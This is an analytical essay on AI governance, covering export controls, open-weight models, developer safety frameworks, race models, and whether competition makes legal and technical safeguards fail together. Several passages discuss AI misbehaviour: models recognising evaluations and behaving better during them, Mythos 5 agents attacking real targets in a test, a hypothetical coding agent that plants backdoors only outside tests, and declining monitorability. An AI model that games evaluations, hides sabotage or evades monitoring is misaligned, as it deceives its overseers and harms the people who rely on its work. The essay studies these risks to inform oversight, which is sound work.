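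Huang told the senators that Nvidia had deployed a tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling by locating its chips. Congress may require something similar. On the day of the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed a group of bills to tighten chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Legislators are also negotiating over the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defense bill. A House committee's version would give Commerce up to a year to require a way to verify that exported chips have not gone to forbidden places. One permitted method is periodic inspection. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger with no legal training, makes the sensible objection that a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can arrange for the right servers to be there.

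### Open-weight models as a substitute

Smuggling chips takes money and organization, but anyone can switch to an open-weight model by downloading it. The US review does not prevent this, because it reportedly leaves out open models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely. In a report dated November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees gave Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to the news site The Record. The chairs called the trend a security risk. They wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

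The companies chose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and good enough. The report shows that switching from closed American models is practical, but it is not evidence that government review drove anyone to switch. The proposed restrictions would bind law-abiding companies, but an attacker could keep using the same models.

A national rule on closed models can therefore delay access to a dangerous ability only until an open-weight model offers it. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on a combined measure of general ability. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AISI found a lag of four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking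 lag at six to seven months. The two groups used different tests, so the higher figure does not mean the gap had widened again.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models, but the time is short. In four months, open-source maintainers working at their known pace of about three patches a day would fix about 360 of the thousands of flaws Anthropic has reported to them, and in seven months about 630.

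A patch can also help attackers before users have installed it. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

A review before release can shorten the time defenders have to prepare. Suppose an open-weight model with the same abilities will appear 120 days after a closed model's planned release, whatever the closed model's developer does. If a review delays the closed model by 30 days and nobody outside the government can use it during that time, defenders have only 90 days with it before attackers get an equivalent. Officials can avoid this loss by letting selected defenders use the model during the review. The loss would also be smaller if the open-weight developers were learning from the closed model's answers, because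 the delay would hold them back too.

Evasion of other rules may shorten the lag. Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, according to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites. Moonshot disputes the filings. Anthropic has also accused Moonshot and two other developers of copying Claude through fraudulent accounts. If both accusations are true, failures of a chip control and a customer check helped Moonshot build a model that anyone can run without a filter or identity check.

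Open-weight models also help defenders, including those without access to restricted programs. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defense that stops one attack can stop millions more. Another expert quoted by The Next Web, Papadatos, considers this overstated, because a criminal group can change tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different defenders, since a software company that hosts AI models can adapt much faster than a hospital.

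### Whether strict rules drive developers away

Strict rules in a large market can spread abroad, although opponents often warn that such rules will make developers leave. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described how this happens in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). A company may follow the market's rules everywhere if it cannot afford to give up that market and making separate versions of its product is expensive. The European Union has often spread its standards this way without persuading any other government to adopt them.

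Companies have responded to strict rules in both ways.

| Rule | What the company did | Where the change applied |
|---|---|---|
| EU privacy law, 2018 | Microsoft extended the law's main rights to all its consumers | Worldwide |
| EU privacy law, 2018 | Facebook moved 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish company's terms to its American company's | Outside Europe, beyond the law's reach |
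| Italian order on ChatGPT, 2023 | OpenAI withdrew the service for about four weeks, then added an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training | Age check in Italy, form across the EU |
| EU rules on data and AI, 2024 | Meta withheld its Llama models that can process images | EU only |
| US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Anthropic shut both models off because it could not tell which users were foreign | Worldwide |

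Facebook said that it would offer the same privacy protections everywhere, but its users in Asia, Africa and Latin America could no longer rely on European law to enforce them. Small companies were more likely to give up. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the privacy law led about a third of them to leave and halved the number of new ones.

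The AI companies in the table responded to rules by changing a service, withholding it or switching it off. None moved its laboratories to escape a rule. The five cases are therefore stronger evidence that a country with strict rules could lose access to a product than that it could lose the industry, though they are too few to rule out the loss of an industry.

The cases also suggest that AI rules are more likely to spread if they govern how a model is trained. A developer can easily add an age check in one country, but training a separate frontier model for each market would be much harder, so the developer may change the version everyone uses instead. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the EU's AI law would spread beyond Europe. A developer can still keep its model out of a strict market, as Meta did. If the weights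 are open, this does little to protect that market, because a license that excludes Europeans does not stop a criminal in Europe from downloading a copy.

The United States can also extend its rules by controlling supplies. Morgan Lewis explains that the US government claims authority over some products made entirely abroad if the manufacturer used American technology. This gives US officials power over factories in Taiwan and data centers in Malaysia, even if they don't sell to Americans. Such controls work less well against companies whose own government objects. Chinese customers, for instance, may be unable to sign a contract that accepts US export controls.

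### Attempts at coordination

Other governments can close smuggling routes that American officials cannot. Singapore is prosecuting the chief executive of Aperia, formerly an official Nvidia cloud partner, over an alleged smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS wants US officials to work with governments in the region and to keep checking where the chips are after a sale. If only one of those countries cooperates, smugglers can reroute shipments through another.

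Agreements on AI models themselves are much weaker. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could help governments notice a danger sooner, but without China, the agreement does little about open-weight models, because Chinese companies make the strongest ones.

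The United States and China have been holding their own talks on AI. After a summit in September, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Chip controls were contentious in the United States at the time, and Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing President Trump over his dealings with Xi Jinping. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account called for AI to stay under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

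A binding agreement between these two governments could cover most of the strongest models, closed and open, and so remove the closest substitutes for a restricted model. Each country would have to enforce rules against its own developers, and neither leader has described such rules.

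## Legal duties that rest on developers' own tests

Legal and technical safeguards can fail together even when no company or country is racing another. Legislators, judges and officials know less about frontier models than developers do, so they often rely on the developers' standards and test results. If those standards are too low, or the tests missed a danger, the legal rules and decisions based on them will have the same flaw.

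### Frameworks that developers write

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which tests and protections the company requires at each level of capability. California made these policies legally binding through SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines as those that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

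The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires such a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the thresholds used to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses them. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a developer that breaks "its own frontier AI framework" owes up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the money.

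Suppose a developer's framework commits it to extra protections for any model that doubles a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus, and tests show that a new model triples it. The developer breaks the law if it releases the model without the protections, but it can legally do so if it first raises the threshold to fivefold. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change. The developer may have a good reason, such as a better test, or it may just want to keep up with a rival. If the attorney general wins a case, a $1 million penalty would be about a millionth of what investors think OpenAI or Anthropic is worth.

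The law still improves on a voluntary promise. A prosecutor can more easily prove that a developer broke its own published commitments than that its engineers used poor judgment, and the developer cannot quietly abandon a protection it has published. SB 53 therefore works best against a company that skips tests it promised to run, and does little about a danger that the company's framework overlooks.

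New York's RAISE Act is similar but not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk says large developers will have to publish frameworks and follow them from January 1, 2027. The amended act also gives New York's financial regulator broad power to make rules. If the regulator used that power to set minimum standards for frameworks, the duty would depend less on what developers choose to write.

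Both state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

The European Union also relies on developers' frameworks, but its AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act presumes a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers that sign it write a safety framework and define their own levels of acceptable risk.

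The Commission can find that a developer has breached the Act if its framework is too weak, even if the developer kept every promise in it. A weaker framework therefore weakens the European duty only if officials fail to notice or choose not to object. The AI Office has so few staff that they could well miss a weakness.

### When a whole industry is careless

Courts in negligence cases often consider industry practice, so if all developers skip the same precaution, each can cite the others in its defense. Public frameworks make this defense easier because a defendant can use them to show that its rivals promised no more than it did.

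Regulators may end up with the same standard. The UK's AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it would work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and that it was not seeking to mandate requirements.

American courts do not have to accept an industry's habits as reasonable. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges toward New York when a gale sank the last barge in each line. Four other tows had taken shelter after a morning forecast. Neither tug received the worse evening forecast because the only radios on board belonged to the masters and did not work. Although few tug companies supplied radios, Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, held the tugs' owner liable. Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must decide what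 care requires.

Lawyers cite the T.J. Hooper case as authority for finding an entire industry careless, but its facts did not require the court to go that far. According to Casebriefsco's *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial court found that radios were almost universal on coastal tugs. Judge Hand disagreed, because only one company supplied its tugs with them, but he also saw no settled custom against them. He could therefore say that the company with radios was right and the others were too slack. Radios were also cheap and reliable, and a judge could easily understand how one would have helped.

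Someone suing an AI developer for negligence has to identify a precaution that would have worked, which may be hard because many of the experts who could do so work for the developers. The case is strongest when another developer has already adopted the precaution, so a single careful company can raise the legal standard for all of them. If that company later drops the precaution, future plaintiffs lose some of their best evidence. Under strict liability, plaintiffs would not have to identify a missed precaution.

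### Tests with the same weakness

Government reviewers run their own tests, but like developers, they give the model a task in an artificial setting and watch what it does. A model that recognizes a test can behave better during it than in real use, which would mislead both the developer and the government.

In 96% of runs of one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can suspect a test without changing its behavior, so this figure does not show that the result was wrong. Anthropic's own audits have the same weakness. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that in 43% of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made. The figure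 for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimated how this awareness changed the model's behavior. Without such an estimate, officials who read the audit cannot tell how much to trust a good result.

A second group of testers can find something new with familiar methods. In July 2026, a month after Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to selected partners, AISI ran a hacking test in which Mythos 5 agents acted against real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model did this in nine of the 43 runs. At that rate, a tester who tried only ten runs would have about a 10% chance of missing this behavior. More runs reduce that chance, but they do not help if the model recognizes every run as a test.

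### Following one missed danger

Suppose a coding agent plants backdoors in software, but only when the work appears to be real. It detects the developer's tests and writes clean code during them, so the developer concludes that its framework requires only ordinary protections and applies for a license.

| Safeguard | Evidence it depends on | Would it catch the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Government license | Tests like the developer's | Probably not |
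| Duty to follow the framework | The developer's test results | No, the developer has complied |
| Identity checks | Customers' documents | No, the customers are honest |
| Monitoring during use | The agent's real work | Possibly |
| A customer's own code review | The finished software | Possibly |
| Emergency withdrawal | A report from someone who noticed | Yes, but only after that report |
| Negligence suit | Proof of harm and carelessness | Only after harm, and the good test results help the developer |
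| Strict liability suit | Proof of harm and its cause | Only after harm |

The best chance of preventing harm comes from people and software that examine the agent's real work. A customer who inspects the code before using it, for example, does not rely on the developer's tests. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

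An example with invented figures shows what a different kind of government test would add. Suppose the developer has missed a danger, officials using similar tests miss it 90% of the time, and monitoring and the customer's review each miss it half the time. If these misses are independent, the chance that nobody notices the danger before harm occurs is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 22.5%. If officials used different tests that missed it only 40% of the time, the chance would fall to 10%.

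If criminals then used a backdoor to shut down a hospital, the hospital could sue. In a negligence case, the developer would cite its good test results, its license and its rivals' similar frameworks in its defense, so the mistake that let the agent onto the market would also help the developer in court.

### Evidence from outside the company

Officials and judges depend less on a developer's tests if other people can see inside the company. That access grew in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examine their most capable internal models. Other reviews were more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own report for August, and Anthropic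 had the right to veto its publication.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much wider access for outside evaluators. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can redact certain kinds of sensitive information and decides what counts as sensitive. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

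Preparing for outside review has already led Anthropic to find a break-in that its own search missed. That search of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests had found only the three break-ins that Anthropic first disclosed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the fourth in a neglected set of transcripts while assembling files for METR. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a setup error had connected the models to the internet. If many developers or officials rely on the same outside tester, an error in its tests can therefore affect all of them.

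*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its employees have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank cannot send its examiners away. The essay is right that METR lacks power, since METR can't stop a release. It can still tell the public and officials about a problem, and they may be able to act.

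A law could require outside review. An early version of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the enacted version left them out. Those auditors would have checked only whether a developer followed its own protocol. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the pledge creates no legal duty. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators.

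Incident reports can reveal dangers that every test missed. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public can report them too. Under the law's definitions, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face may fit neither description. Developers can report only the incidents they notice, and independent researchers may never see the reports because they are exempt from public records requests.

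Employees may notice such things first. SB 53 forbids developers to punish or silence staff responsible for managing these risks who have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The law protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. It would not have protected the people who told Mills in November that internal models were hard to contain. An engineer who sees a model misbehave during ordinary work could give the attorney general evidence that does not come from a test.

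## Whether competition defeats legal and technical safeguards together

Competition could make legal and technical safeguards fail together because it gives engineers and officials the same reason to hurry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how a race could encourage programmers to loosen the restraints on a system and lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

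### The argument premise by premise

The argument starts from the premise that racing raises the safety tax, the cost of making a system safer. Suppose that a month of extra testing costs a developer $200 million in lost sales. If a rival is about to release a comparable model, the same month might also bring a 30% chance of losing customers worth $3 billion, which adds $900 million to the expected cost. The tests haven't changed, but the tax has risen from $200 million to $1.1 billion. (These figures are invented.)

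The next premise is that developers respond to competition by cutting tests and expensive protections. They have the most reason to cut work that customers never notice. A model that insults people loses business, so developers will keep training their models to be polite. They have less reason to pay for a long search for signs of sabotage, which brings in no revenue.

The last premise is that competition also weakens the law. A developer loses more from a month's wait for a license when it is in a race, so it has more reason to lobby against licensing. A government that wants its own companies to beat another country's has more reason to listen. If all the premises are true, the legal and technical safeguards are least dependable at the same time.

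The argument requires only that racing make both legal and technical safeguards more likely to fail, not that it cause both to fail every time. But the argument fails if any of its premises is false. If governments responded to a race by tightening their rules, for example, legal safeguards would be strongest when technical safeguards were weakest, and competition would make joint failure less likely.

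### How a race lowers safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of the first two premises. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

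A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens 1/n of the time. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

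s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n).

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams and the same enmity and μ, the risk is 80%. Halving the two teams' enmity reduces their risk to zero. A larger μ also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

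More information makes the race more dangerous. If two fully hostile teams know each other's capability, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

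Armstrong and colleagues' result about information is awkward for lawmakers, since many AI laws require disclosure. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time in response to each other, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model each team chooses its safety level once. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can build a larger lead before its rival reacts if it can hide its progress for a while. Disclosure therefore looks more useful when firms are trying to keep one another to a slower pace.

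Fudenberg and Koh also found that rivals do not always race. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research. A disaster ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can pace themselves without any law. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can persist, because each firm does what it expects the other to do.

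The comparison behind this is fairly simple. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Starting level with safety research, both firms do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together if the effective hazard, roughly the rate at which racing brings disaster, is at least

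(1 − g) × (α − β).

If racing together would raise profits by 4% a year and safety research moves at half of top speed, a hazard of only 2% a year is enough to make racing together worse for the firms. A law might do a lot of good at intermediate levels of risk, where firms could be stuck in a race that neither wants. At low risk, it would have to work against the firms' interests. In practice, firms decide based on the risk their executives believe in, so those that wrongly think their models are safe would race when they should not.

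An experiment suggests that competitive pressure is stronger on those who are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, and were more likely to keep choosing it after both sides had done so. Participants in a game don't have the lawyers and safety teams that a company has, so the experiment is a poor substitute for a real race, but the finding is a reason to watch the developers in second and third place as closely as the leader.

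### Which technical safeguards a race removes

A developer that wants to save money or time won't drop all its safeguards equally. Dung and Mai assessed seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. One condition was a low willingness or ability to pay a safety tax. The other six were technical, such as a sudden jump in a model's abilities, early deception, or collusion between AI systems.

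| Technique | How it works | Does refusal to pay a safety tax threaten it? | Technical conditions that threaten it, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | No | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers against written principles | No | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | No | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | Unclear | 5 |
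| Representation engineering | Engineers find and change the model's internal representation of ideas such as honesty | No | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | Yes | 0, with 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger one on the results | Yes | 1 |

Only two techniques clearly carry a safety tax large enough that racing developers might drop them: Scientist AI, which would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification, which needs a person to break down every task. A race would not lead developers to abandon human feedback, which costs little and makes a model more useful to customers. So the premise that racing developers cut safeguards holds for only some techniques.

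Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization share almost all their failure modes because all three rely on the same standard way of training a model. The two expensive techniques have far fewer failure modes. Competition could therefore leave a developer with safeguards that are likely to fail together, and discourage it from adding the ones most likely to work when those fail. Representation engineering is a partial exception, since it costs little and has only two of the technical failure modes.

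These judgments are exploratory, and some are debatable. For example, Dung and Mai's summary lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but elsewhere they wrote that AIs working on separate parts of a task might deceive and collude. They also left out governance, so their analysis doesn't cover whether an unwillingness to pay for safety weakens the law as well. To get around that unwillingness, they suggested that publicly funded projects develop the expensive techniques, since such projects don't have to fear losing customers to a rival.

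### What a race does to the combined risk

An example shows how much a shared cause could matter. As before, the technical safeguard fails 10% of the time on average and the legal one 20%. Now suppose that companies race 30% of the time, and that racing raises these failure rates to 25% and 50%. The rates in calmer periods must then be about 3.6% and 7.1% to keep the averages the same. Within each period, the safeguards fail independently.

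| | Share of the time | Technical safeguard fails | Legal safeguard fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 30% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Calm | 70% | 0.036 | 0.071 | 0.0026 |
| Overall | 100% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.039 |

The overall risk of joint failure is

0.3 × 0.125 + 0.7 × 0.0026 ≈ 0.039,

nearly twice the 0.02 expected if the safeguards were independent. When the technical safeguard has failed, the legal one fails 39% of the time instead of 20%. An inspector who checked only each safeguard's average record would not notice, because both averages are the same as before.

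About 95% of the joint failures happen during races. Making the technical safeguard perfect in calm periods would therefore lower the risk only from 0.039 to 0.0375. Halving the time that companies spend racing would lower it to about 0.021.

In this example, the law still halves the risk during a race, from 0.25 to 0.125. Competition would defeat the law completely only if the law failed every time the technical safeguards did.

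These numbers are all illustrative. Nobody has measured how strongly the failures of legal and technical safeguards for AI are correlated, and there have been too few cases to estimate the correlation. The alternative is to look at what companies and governments have done under pressure.

### What developers have done

The clearest evidence that competition weakens safeguards is Anthropic's change to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the original 2023 policy, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). The new version, announced on February 24, 2026, does not include that commitment (Anthropic, 2026).

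The company gave competition as a reason. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

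This reasoning may well be sound. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that chooses complete safety on its own usually loses to a more reckless one. Anthropic also included public risk reports and outside review in the new policy. But a pause was the most demanding protection in the old policy, and the company dropped it while citing its rivals, as the argument predicts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, formally addresses rivals in an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

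Anthropic calls the policy a voluntary framework. Under California's SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking the framework it publishes. But if it weakened that framework to keep up with a rival, it would remove both the technical protection and the legal duty to provide it at once. The law also gives a cautious developer a small reason to promise less, because it can be fined for breaking any extra promises it makes.

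The evidence about OpenAI is more mixed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the company's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. That fits the argument that competition defeats safeguards, but executives can dismiss warnings for reasons unrelated to competition.

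On the other hand, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August because of its hacking abilities. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026). In both cases OpenAI seems to have accepted a competitive disadvantage for the sake of safety. But later in September it still presented a range of products designed to make AI more capable and independent.

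In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories know the industry well, but they are not neutral, because the claim also excuses their own employers for going fast. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow everyone at once.

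### What governments have done

The US government's plan to review frontier models is the best example of officials loosening a rule in a race. A draft of the June 2026 order would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days. Tillipman recounts that the White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony but canceled it hours beforehand. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had reportedly objected by phone. The loudest public objection was that the order would slow American developers in their race with China. Twelve days later, the president signed a version that limited the review to 30 days.

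A shorter review could miss a lot. Suppose that reviewers had an 80% chance of finding a particular flaw in 90 days and were equally likely to find it on any day they were still looking. In 30 days they would have a chance of only about 42%, so the chance of missing it would rise from 20% to 58%. (The 80% is invented.)

The change also had a practical argument behind it, because at the recent pace of releases a 90-day review could have lasted until after a model's successor was ready. Some critics worried less about China than about a voluntary review turning into a license. The review survived, although its strongest opponents wanted it dropped.

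President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws is another example. In it, he presented light regulation as necessary to win a race with foreign adversaries. So far the order has had little effect on the main safety laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California and New York went ahead with theirs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists an Illinois law, SB 315, among the transparency laws that Anthropic helped pass, and dates it to early 2026.

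Having several levels of government gives legal safeguards some protection. A president who worries about competition with China may want to remove a rule that a state legislator, who answers to different voters, wants to keep. Congress could still remove this protection by passing a law that overrides state rules.

Events in September 2026 support the argument less well, because developers asked for restraint and the government did not require it. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and warned that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom". Within nine hours, the leaders of the three other biggest AI labs had publicly agreed with him. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know the call for a slowdown was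 another attempt at regulatory capture or an election stunt.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu describes it as a one-page pact that the president called "morally binding" and that relies on companies to police themselves. It calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, but it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Amodei signed it and called it only "a start".

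Some developers have asked for binding rules, though asking for a law is much easier than obeying one. In June Amodei proposed mandatory outside tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and wanted the government to have the power to block a model that failed. His second essay on pacing, in November, went further. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its five principles for legislation, which include a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But other developers and investors have spent heavily on candidates who favor light regulation.

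The strongest evidence against the argument is that the US government tightened its control during the race. It forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June and asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials did this because they had seen a specific danger, even though both companies are among the country's best hopes of staying ahead of China.

Competition between countries can strengthen some legal safeguards. The rules that make data centers investigate their Chinese customers exist largely because the United States wants to keep its lead. A country in a race has reason to tighten rules that slow its rival and loosen those that slow its own companies. But the rules it has reason to loosen, such as review before release, offer more protection against a catastrophe that begins at home.

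The American record suggests that officials relax a rule when its burden is obvious and the danger is still abstract, and tighten control once someone has demonstrated the danger. The evidence is only a few cases from one country. If the pattern holds, the law will protect fairly well against weaknesses that outsiders have found but poorly against those nobody has noticed. The developer's own tests will have missed the unnoticed weaknesses too, so competition would do the most damage where legal and technical safeguards already tend to fail together.

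### Rules that bind every rival

Supporters of regulation reply that law can remove the pressure to skip precautions by requiring them of every developer, so that a developer that takes them doesn't fall behind its rivals.

In the race model, two hostile teams with μ = 1 and no information about capability each choose a safety level of 0.5. Each then has a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of succeeding if it wins, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If a law makes both teams choose complete safety, each still wins half the time, but the winner always succeeds, so each team's expected payoff doubles to 0.5. Neither team would choose complete safety alone, because its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 12.5% if the other stayed at 0.5.

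A voluntary promise can help in the same example. If one team commits to complete safety and the other believes it, the other team can win while taking fewer shortcuts, and its best response is to raise its own safety to about 0.82. The risk of disaster then falls from 50% to about 12%. But the rival has to believe the promise, and Anthropic's change to its policy shows that a company can withdraw one.

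Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compared voluntary restraint with a common rule. In its scenario, three companies start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a rule, they get there in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule limits the share of computing power that each company may spend on making AI more capable, at the level that is best for the companies jointly. Under this rule they take 69 months, which gives safety researchers time to learn, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 4.1%. If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less.

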